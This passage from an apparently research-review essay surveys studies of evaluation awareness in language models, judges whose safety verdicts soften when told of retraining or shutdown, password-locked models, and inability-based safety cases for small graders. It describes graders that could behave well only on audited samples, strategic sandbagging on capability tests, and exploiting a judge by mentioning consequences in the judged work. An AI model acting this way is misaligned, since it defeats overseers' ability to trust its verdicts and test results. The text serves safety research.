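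In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) added the Qwen models back to the analysis. He applied the same kind of probe to the same 400 prompts and also asked each model to label every prompt "evaluation" or "deployment" (ordinary use). Half of the prompts were tests, so guessing would get half of the labels right.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Best probe (AUROC) | Correct labels |
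| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 52% |

In Gemma 2, both measures fell as size increased, and in Qwen 2.5 neither rose steadily. To look for signs that the models had memorised the prompts, Manek gave them the first 60% of a sample of questions and compared their continuations with the real ones. The Qwen models did no better than the others, so memorisation of these prompts is a poor reason for leaving the Qwen models out. His largest model has 32 billion parameters, so he can't say whether the trend would reappear between 32 and 70 billion. Still, two of the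 three newly tested families do not follow the law, so it is not much use for predicting how aware a particular grader will be.

The largest comparison, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), found that larger models were only slightly better at telling tests from real conversations. The study had 37 open-weight models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, classify 500 chat transcripts. Models with up to 2 billion parameters scored close to chance, and AUROC rose by only about 0.07 with a tenfold increase in parameters. The best model, Qwen3 14B, reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study and 0.789 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

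Instruction tuning mattered more, adding between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family. Gemma 2 9B gained the most, and on the average trend a model would have to be more than 200 times larger to gain as much. Part of these gains could come from better question answering rather than better recognition of tests. Letting Qwen3 models reason before answering made almost no difference.

Newer and larger models do better. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and found AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. It used different transcripts, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for the 37 open-weight models. A question that worked well for one model could leave another near chance. Using the same questions for every model understated awareness by up to 0.08, about as much as a tenfold increase in size added in Nayan and colleagues'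 results. Some of the small models that looked unable to recognise a test may therefore have received a question that didn't suit them.

### Why probes and answers disagree

Of the 11 models Manek tested, Llama 3.2 1B had the strongest probe reading, but its answers were no better than guesses. Gemma 2 2B had a weaker reading but gave by far the best answers. A developer who used probes would therefore worry most about a different model than one who asked questions.

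The researcher gives a probe labelled examples and picks the layer where the two kinds of prompt are easiest to separate. To answer correctly without this help, the model has to find the relevant information itself, connect it with words such as "evaluation", and produce a usable answer. Llama 3.2 1B often failed at the last step, since only 60% of its responses contained a label that Manek could read.

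But if the test prompts cover different topics from the ordinary ones, a probe can separate them by topic, even if the model never treats the topic as a sign of a test. So when a probe does well but the model answers poorly, the model may have information it fails to use, as Mistral 7B did with false beliefs, or the probe may have found an irrelevant difference between the prompts.

Nayan and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B correctly labelled 57.5% of the prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. When they added an introduction to each prompt, its accuracy fell to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original prompts still separated the altered ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.991). They concluded that the change had destroyed the model's answer but left its internal representation intact.

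Part of the fall may have a simpler explanation, which is that the wording of the introduction made "test" a reasonable answer. It described the assistant as an AI that was undergoing testing and that training would modify if it did not comply with certain criteria. Accuracy on real tests rose by 5 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary prompts fell by 52.5 points because the model classified many of them as tests.

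Just paraphrasing the prompts in neutral language significantly reduced accuracy in 13 of 36 models, which is better evidence that the answers are fragile. A grader's answer when asked directly whether it is being tested is therefore an unreliable measure of what it can detect, and a probe reading indicates only that something in the activations differs.

### Separating the format of a test from its purpose

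Benchmark questions usually have a recognisable format, often four lettered options or a neat word problem with one correct answer, while people who want help write more loosely. A model could therefore score well at telling tests from real requests just by recognising the layout, a shallow cue much like the word "thinks" in belief stories.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated evaluation awareness from format sensitivity by using four sets of prompts. The first two were the usual kinds, benchmark questions and real requests to a chatbot. The third contained real requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The fourth contained the opening lines of dialogues from a conversational benchmark, which read like casual chat. Devbunova used activations from Llama 3.1 8B to train one probe on the first two sets and another on all four.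 The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual two kinds | Probe trained on all four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Benchmark items that look casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The probe trained in the usual way had learned to detect the prompt's layout rather than its style of language, since a formal, academic tone had almost no effect on it. Many earlier claims about evaluation awareness rely on probes trained this way.

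The other probe suggests that the model's activations also contain information about purpose, but this is less certain because Devbunova tested it on new prompts from the same four sources used to train it. The probe could have learned to recognise each source, for example by the typical first line of a practice dialogue, without learning what distinguishes tests in general. She acknowledges that some of the sets are only stand-ins for what they are meant to represent.

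Nayan and colleagues asked 32 models to judge the same four kinds of prompt. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well on transcripts dropped to chance. Gemma 2 9B went from 0.676 to 0.508, and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491. Both correctly gave high scores to benchmark questions, but they also gave high scores to real requests that looked like them.

Gemma 3 1B had the best AUROC, although models in its size range had scored near chance on transcripts. Only 41.7% of its labels were correct, which is possible because AUROC depends on how a model ranks the prompts, not on the threshold it uses to label them. Across all the models, performance on transcripts did not predict performance on this test.

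This test may be too harsh. Most people would probably also call a request for help a test once someone had rewritten it as a question with four lettered options, so a model that does the same isn't obviously wrong. The result shows that smaller models depend heavily on format, but not that they would miss a test that a careful person would catch.

A model used as a grader could also respond to an audit based on format alone. If its developers audit it by slipping in flawed programs from a well-known benchmark, it could recognise the layout and behave well on those programs and badly on the rest, without understanding why anyone was testing it. Re-checking a random sample of its ordinary verdicts would avoid giving it this cue.

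### The reasons that models give

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to judge whether prompts came from a test or real use and explain their reasoning. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, then sorted the explanations by their main reason. Some explanations fitted none of the categories in the table, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

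| Model | Parameters (billions) | Format | Artificial-looking details | Familiar benchmark | Purpose of the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 43.5% | 52.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.8 | 38.5% | 51.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 35.5% | 58.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 30.5% | 39.0% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 33.5% | 32.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 14 | 28.0% | 32.0% | 17.5% | 19.5% |

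"Artificial-looking details" are things like a city called Exampleville or a variable named `key_alpha`. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, these details and the format together made up at least 90% of the stated reasons, and almost none of the reasons concerned the prompt's purpose. Reasoning about purpose became noticeable at 8 billion parameters. At 14 billion, it accounted for almost a fifth of the reasons, while surface features still made up 60%.

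Explanations like these don't always match what produced an answer, as Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge. Their prompt also told the models to point out "specific structural or semantic evidence", which may have led models of every size to cite format more often. It can't explain why the larger models gave different reasons, because all the models received the same instruction.

A measurement that does not rely on what the models say also supports the trend. Singh and Chaudhary estimated how much each token in a prompt contributed to the choice between "evaluation" and "deployment". In Phi-3 Mini, the most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution, compared with about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. The smaller model was apparently reacting to a few words or symbols, while the larger one drew on more of the text. The comparison involves only two models, though, and a model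 that draws on a whole prompt isn't necessarily reasoning about why someone wrote it.

Reasoning about purpose is more relevant to the capability-limit argument, since a grader that reasons about why it is seeing a program could go on to reason about who will see the verdict. On this evidence, a 1-billion-parameter grader is unlikely to do so unaided, and a 14-billion-parameter one sometimes might. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and Singh and Chaudhary did not test whether newer models of the same sizes reason differently.

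### From noticing to acting

A model that recognises a test may not mention it, and may not behave any differently. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open-weight models represent internally with what they say. The models had 7 to 49 billion parameters and included Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Gemma 4. The researchers built probes from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. In every model, the probe at one or more layers separated real conversations from an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7.

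The models almost never showed clear signs of knowing they were being tested. Heidari and colleagues sampled 3,000 responses to the honesty benchmark from each model and had GPT-5.4 rate each response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test). At least 93.9% of every model's responses scored 0, and nearly all the others scored 1, for weak or ambiguous signs. No model scored 3 on more than six of its responses (0.2%).

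The probe also failed to predict which prompts would draw a comment. The correlation between its reading and the rating was below 0.19 in every layer of every model, and in four of the six models a random direction did just as well. With so few ratings above 0, there was little to predict, so this isn't strong evidence that the reading and the rating are unrelated.

Steering the activations towards the "evaluator" side raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. This effect may not involve any recognition of a test. Heidari and colleagues derived the steering direction from prompts about evaluators, so adding it might simply make a model more likely to mention evaluation. They note that their results do not establish that the models adapt strategically to oversight.

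Probes could already separate tests from real conversations in the Olmo 3 base models, and did so more clearly after the first stage of instruction tuning, which trains the model on example answers. The share of responses with any sign of awareness rose at the same stage, from 0.5% to 3.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Instruction tuning therefore seems to strengthen a distinction already present in the base model and to make the model more likely to mention it.

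To find out whether models act on such cues, Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. The models were probably reacting to any hint that the answer mattered, not just to being watched, because a model that behaved well only for tests should have become less careful in a real situation.

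A steering experiment by Nayan and colleagues fits even less well with strategic behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmful requests more often when steered towards its internal representation of "evaluation" and less often when steered towards "deployment". The shifts were about 7.5 percentage points, and steering it in random directions had no such effect. A model hiding bad behaviour from its testers would have shifted the opposite way.

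The models best at spotting tests were also the least affected by changes of framing, even after adjusting for size. If recognising a test normally led a model to change its behaviour, these models should have been affected most. Better training might well produce both good detection and steady behaviour, so this doesn't show that detection makes a model safer. A scheming grader needs to notice a test and then adapt to it, and the result does suggest that these two abilities don't reliably occur together in models of this size. According to research summarised in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), only a minority of models behave noticeably differently when they believe nobody is watching.

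### Judges told what a verdict would cause

All of these studies test models that answer questions or requests. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested models as judges, which is closer to grading. Three models labelled responses to questions as safe or unsafe: a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 72B, and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. Only the first two are anywhere near the size of a small grader.

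Every judge scored the same 1,520 responses under four different instructions. The plain version told the judge only that it was a helpful assistant. The other three each added a short notice of one consequence of the scores: retraining for models with consistently low scores, permanent shutdown for models with consistently low scores, or release to millions of users for models with consistently high scores.

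The responses ranged from clearly safe answers and refusals to openly harmful ones. The notices had the most effect on ambiguous answers, such as a description of dangerous household chemical mixtures that leaves out safety advice. The table shows how many of these ambiguous answers each judge called unsafe on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and WildGuard.

| Judge | Requests | Plain instruction | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
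| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | HarmBench | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | WildGuard | 34.9% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | WildGuard | 41.3% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | WildGuard | 43.3% | 40.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% |

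The largest change on these two sets was the fall from 33.1% to 23.3%, which means the 32-billion-parameter judge missed almost a third of the ambiguous answers it had previously flagged. On HarmBench, all three judges became more lenient towards ambiguous answers under every notice. On WildGuard, the results were mixed, and Qwen2.5 72B was never more lenient.

Gupta and colleagues made 72 comparisons of this kind, across three judges, three notices, four types of response and two sets of requests. They report that 58 showed no increase in strictness, but their full tables show 56. The share of responses called unsafe fell in 46 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. Falls clearly outnumber rises, but the 72 results are weaker evidence than 72 independent ones would be, because all three notices are compared with the same set of plain verdicts. If a judge happened to be unusually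 strict on that plain run, all three comparisons would show a fall.

The average effect is small. Gupta and colleagues report 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the notice, but averaging the figures in their full tables gives only 0.3 to 2.6. On a third set of questions, about general knowledge and writing, the two larger judges became more lenient towards flawed answers, by up to 12.5 points, but stricter towards refusals, by up to 11.3.

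DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched that reasoning in 4,560 judgments for any reference to the consequences and found none. They conclude that overseers could not detect the bias by reading a judge's reasoning. The complete absence of matches is surprising, and the search may have missed some of the text, because its terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which one would expect to appear occasionally in long discussions of harmful requests. If the search did work, the judge's verdicts changed without any mention of the consequences in its written reasoning.

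### Strategy or a learned reaction to wording

Gupta and colleagues mostly favour the explanation that the judges passed bad answers out of a habit of avoiding conflict, which models pick up when developers train them to please people. They think it less likely that the judges were trying to save other models from retraining, which would be a serious problem for anyone relying on weaker evaluators. Their main reason is that the deployment notice made the judges more lenient on average. They had expected it to make them stricter, since an unsafe model would now reach millions of people. They call this result a paradox and take it as a sign that the judges were not reasoning about consequences.

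The deployment result is a paradox only if the judge cares about the users. A judge that favoured the other model would be lenient under all three notices, passing that model's answers to spare it retraining, to keep it from being shut down, and to get it deployed. The deployment result therefore can't by itself rule out that the judge was acting strategically.

Other results count against the idea that the judges planned to help other models. Permanent shutdown is worse than retraining, and Gupta and colleagues expected it to have the stronger effect, but averaged over HarmBench and WildGuard, it had the weaker effect for all three judges. The deployment notice also made DeepSeek-R1 more lenient on three of the four types of response in HarmBench but stricter on all four in WildGuard. Both sets consist of harmful requests, so a judge planning to help other models would have had the same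 reason to do so in both.

Verdicts can also shift for no apparent strategic reason. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o choose the better of two answers, each labelled with the year it was supposedly written. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when they swapped the labels. Its explanations never mentioned the dates. GPT-4o had no plausible interest in promoting recent writing, but like the judges in *Context Over Content*, it changed its verdicts without mentioning the cause.

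Extra context can also make a judge stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five model overseers the same work with more or less detailed records of how another model had done it. The detailed records led some of the overseers to reject sound work more often, even though the records didn't mention consequences for anyone. The text around a piece of work evidently affects how judges assess it, and whether it makes them stricter or more lenient depends on the text.

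A learned reaction to wording is therefore the better explanation of the leniency, though the experiment was not designed to settle the question. It didn't include a notice of similar length and urgency that left out the consequences, so some of the effect may come from the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" or the mention of a safety audit. It also didn't test a notice saying that models with *high* scores would be retrained. That notice should make a judge stricter if it is protecting other models, but a judge that reacts leniently to any serious-sounding prompt should remain lenient.

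The notices also described what would happen to the model under review, but not whether anyone would check the judge's own verdicts. The experiment therefore tests how judges respond to consequences for that model, not how they respond to oversight of themselves.

Even if the judge has no motive for its reaction, the reaction can do much of the same damage to people who depend on its verdicts. A stronger model that knew about the reaction could try to exploit it by mentioning in its work that a low score would lead to retraining, and the judge would not need to understand the plan for it to succeed. Gupta and colleagues put their notices in the system prompt, which the developer normally controls, and did not test whether the same words have any effect in the response being judged.

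## What a failed test shows about inability

According to the capability-limit argument, a failed test is evidence that a model lacks an ability, and a model without that ability can't subvert its overseers. The second claim holds only under certain conditions. The strength of the evidence depends on how often a model with the ability would fail the same test.

### What follows from a missing ability

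A model can't carry out a strategy that requires an ability it lacks, whatever its goals. For example, a grader that can't tell which of its verdicts people re-check can't aim its sabotage at the others, so people can rule out that strategy without knowing whether the grader would pursue it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses four kinds of argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first is that the system is totally unable to cause one. The others appeal to strong control measures, to the system's trustworthiness, or, for much more powerful systems, to the judgment of credible AI advisors.

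A missing ability rules out only the strategies that need it. A grader that can't follow beliefs about beliefs will struggle to bluff a reviewer who expects deception, but it could still pass flawed programs at random or whenever a certain phrase appears. A claim of inability should therefore name the strategy it rules out. Anthropic (2025) did something like this for Claude Opus 4. It had strong evidence against routes to harm that require the model to act very reliably over a long time and evade detection, but weaker evidence against other routes.

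The ability must also not come from anything the model is given. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt gets the model to show it, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the capability. Such a prompt may ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but it may not include a French–English dictionary.

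That definition works for measuring a model on its own. But a model that can't translate unaided can still translate with a dictionary, and a grader's prompt may contain similar help. The prompt includes the developer's instructions, text by the stronger model, and perhaps some example verdicts. If the stronger model writes there that nobody re-runs the tests for this module, the grader would not have to work out what its reviewers know. Similarly, GPT-5.4 played hide-and-seek better when researchers told it what its opponent expected.

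A developer could check for this by running each test twice, once as usual and once with the missing information stated. If the model fails the first version but acts correctly on the second, it can do the task once someone supplies the information.

### How much one failure should change the estimate

Suppose that before any testing a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a grader can work out what its reviewers know. The developer has a test that 80% of models with this ability pass, and the grader fails it. Assume for now that no model passes without the ability. Bayes' rule then gives:

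P(has the ability, given a failure) = (0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.06 / 0.76 ≈ 8%

Suppose 300 of 1,000 models have an ability, and a test detects it in 80% of them. Then 240 of the 300 pass and 60 fail. The 700 models without the ability all fail. So 60 of the 760 failures, or about 8%, come from models that have the ability. If the test detects the ability only 40% of the time, 180 of the 300 fail, and the share rises to 180 of 880, or about 20%.

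The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. If a developer starts with a 60% chance that the model has the ability, instead of 30%, a failure on the better test lowers that chance to about 23%. A developer should probably start with a higher estimate for a newer model than for an older one of the same size.

Shallow cues undermine the assumption that nobody passes without the ability. Suppose that a cue such as the word "thinks" lets half of the models without the ability pass:

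| Pass rate with the ability | Pass rate without it | Chance that a model that failed has the ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0% | 8% |
| 40% | 0% | 20% |
| 80% | 50% | 15% |
| 40% | 50% | 34% |

In the last row, failing the test *raises* the estimate above the original 30%, because models with the ability fail more often than models without it. A failure counts as evidence of inability only when the ability makes passing more likely.

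The second and third rows matter more in practice. If half of incapable models pass an easy test by luck or by using cues, a model that fails it still has a 15% chance of having the ability. That chance is 20% after failing a strict test that no incapable model passes, because most capable models fail it too. Altered false-belief stories guard against cues, but people also do worse on them, so the changes probably make capable models fail more often. An overseer looking for evidence of inability may therefore learn more from a failure on the plain story than from one on the altered story.

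Even 8% is too high to settle the matter. Balesni and colleagues multiply the chance that a model can scheme by the chance that it will. If scheming requires the tested ability, and nothing outside the model supplies it, the chance that the model can scheme is at most 8%. That reduces the risk considerably, but a developer relying on thousands of verdicts would still want to know something about the chance that it will.

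### Demands that hide an ability

A test can be hard because of what developmental psychologists call task demands, which are difficulties unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. A child may fail a belief question because she didn't understand it, forgot part of the story, or couldn't hold back her first response. As Hu and Frank (2024) explain in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, a test with fewer such demands is not necessarily easier. For example, an arithmetic test with larger numbers is harder but still tests arithmetic, while turning the sums into word problems makes it test reading as well.

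Hu and Frank wanted to know whether these demands hurt weaker models more. They gave 13 base models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the same material in a more demanding and a less demanding form:

- For number patterns and trick questions, models either had to write the answer themselves or had the probabilities of fixed answers compared.
- For word prediction and grammar, models either answered a question about the text or had the probabilities they gave to words and sentences read off directly.

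The less demanding form generally gave better results, and the difference tended to be larger in smaller models. This link with size was statistically significant for number patterns, word prediction and grammar (barely for grammar, at p = 0.046), but not for the trick questions. The Pythia models mostly showed no such trend. Hu and Frank also tested ten checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo on number patterns and word prediction. Both abilities appeared earlier in training with the less demanding form.

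The Pythia and OLMo models did little better than chance when asked which of two sentences was more grammatical. A developer who relied on that question might conclude that the models had learned almost no grammar, but their low scores were partly due to difficulty answering questions about grammar.

However, less demanding tests can also overstate a model's ability. In one of the trick questions, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3, and the correct one is $1.50. Small models gave correct answers a slightly higher probability than tempting ones, but gave other, unusual answers a higher probability than either. Comparing only the probabilities of the correct and tempting answers would count this as success, although the model would seldom produce the right answer.

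None of the four areas involved theory of mind, so it is uncertain how much task demands explain small models' failures on belief stories. The 192-passage test already uses the less demanding method, and instruction-tuned models did slightly better on average when Trott and colleagues asked them a direct question instead. But those models have practice in answering questions, while Hu and Frank tested only base models, so what counts as a demand evidently depends on a model's training.

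A test that asks a small model to write out a plan for deceiving a reviewer could miss an ability that would still influence the model's verdicts as a grader. Grading requires the model to read long programs, follow instructions and keep to a format, and these demands might prevent it from using the ability, just as a test's format can. In that case, the ability would pose no threat. But the final step of grading is only a choice between "pass" and "fail", which is much easier than writing out a plan.

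### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

To find out how often a test detects an ability, researchers need models that they know have it. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For example, a 7-billion-parameter coding model imitated Pythia 1B's poor answers unless the prompt contained the password. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability by further training without the password. The models probably had any ability recovered this way already, whereas in most training experiments it is unclear whether the training revealed an ability or taught it.

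The researchers tested programming, mathematics, finding bugs in code, and multiple-choice questions on many subjects. On tasks with long answers, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one locked subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. Training on a subject that had never been locked was much less effective.

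Poor examples worked less well. When the answers came from Llama 7B, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their real ability, and adding more examples didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of an evaluation in which Anthropic trained Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude model.

They also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers without giving the model any examples. This often recovered most of the ability in programming and fault-finding, but only if the model's visible performance was good enough to begin with. A model that produced words at random learned nothing, and in mathematics the models imitating Pythia 1B so rarely reached a right answer that there was little to reward.

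When reinforcement learning doesn't improve a small model that fails nearly every question, the model may lack the ability, or it may never have produced the behaviour that would have earned a reward. The second explanation could apply to the half-billion-parameter model that learned almost nothing about OpenToM through reinforcement learning but did better with supervised training.

In another respect, inability should be easier to establish in small models. Greenblatt and colleagues worry most about models whose hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the training examples, but people can write excellent examples of working out what a reviewer knows. If a 3-billion-parameter grader is trained on a varied set of these examples and still fails on new kinds of question, that is much better evidence of inability than a failed prompt.

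The locked models are only a rough guide to natural cases, and none of the experiments hid strategic reasoning. The models follow a simple rule based on a password, and the researchers trained their best behaviour into them, so it may be easier to bring out than an ability that a model acquired by accident. In a toy experiment with models of 18 million parameters, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards.

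Unlike a test of arithmetic, a test of strategic reasoning measures an ability that could help a model fail on purpose. A model that understands why overseers are testing it for this ability has a reason to fail, and the better it is at strategy, the more convincingly it could do so. The test would then be least reliable for the best strategists, which are the models that matter most. Developers could also conceal what their models can do, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' emissions. Overseers can look for deliberate failure in a model's written reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped it judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately.

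Deliberate failure is a minor worry for a 1-billion-parameter grader acting alone, because failing on purpose would itself require much of the ability being tested. It is a larger worry if someone else has trained the grader, because the password-locked models needed no understanding of evaluation to perform below their ability.

### When failures add up

Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that no one should judge a model by a single test, and that inability becomes the natural explanation when a model repeatedly fails different tests. The arithmetic supports this if the failures are independent. The table again starts from 30%. Each test detects the ability only 40% of the time, and no model passes without it.

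| Tests failed | Chance of having the ability, if failures are independent | Chance, if one obstacle causes every failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 13% | 20% |
| 3 | 8% | 20% |
| 5 | 3% | 20% |

Three mediocre tests can together be as informative as one good test. But if a model that has the ability being tested fails because it can't follow the instructions, and every test uses similar instructions, a second failure adds no evidence to the first. Forty false-belief stories in the same format are therefore closer to one test than to forty.

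A useful set of tests would therefore vary the obstacles as well as the stories. It might compare probabilities in one test and allow written reasoning in another, use a game whose rules need little explanation, and include training on good examples. Models of about a billion parameters come closest to failing every kind of test. They have scored near chance both on the 192 belief passages and at distinguishing tests from real conversations, although researchers mostly used different models for the two tests.

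Larger models have often passed some tests when given a variety of them. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, did very well on one set of belief stories but badly at hide-and-seek. Counting only the failures overstates the case for inability. If a model passes even one test and no cue can explain the pass, it has the ability in at least one setting, however many other tests it has failed.

A clean record in ordinary use also counts as repeated evidence. METR (2026) drew part of its confidence from weeks of deployment without major incidents when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Such a record is strongest as evidence about harms that people would notice. It is weaker evidence about a grader, because a sabotaged verdict looks like an ordinary mistake.

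### Inability arguments for the strongest models

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would probably rely on inability, for example by claiming that a model stays below a set of capability thresholds. It expected such arguments to become less central as models crossed those thresholds. Two years later, developers still use them. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 claims that the model cannot undermine the company's alignment assessment, which checks for dangerous goals and behaviour. It bases this claim partly on the model's limited reliability on complex tasks.

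The clearest recent example comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers, who work at METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

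The review was fairly brief and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions. The review's conclusion shows how heavily a case can depend on an inability argument when the other arguments are weak. If the estimate of the models' abilities is wrong, little else supports the conclusion.

That estimate is getting harder to make. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It drew on the trend from earlier models, some information from Anthropic, and the model's lapses, such as misreading subtle instructions and focusing on the wrong measures of success.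 In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Small graders still fail many tests, so developers have more evidence of inability for them than for Mythos 5. METR's reviewers were asking whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which would probably take many difficult steps, and a weakness at any of them could stop it. But a grader can do harm with one wrong verdict, so limited capability is weaker evidence that a model can't misuse the position of grader than that it can't cause a catastrophe.
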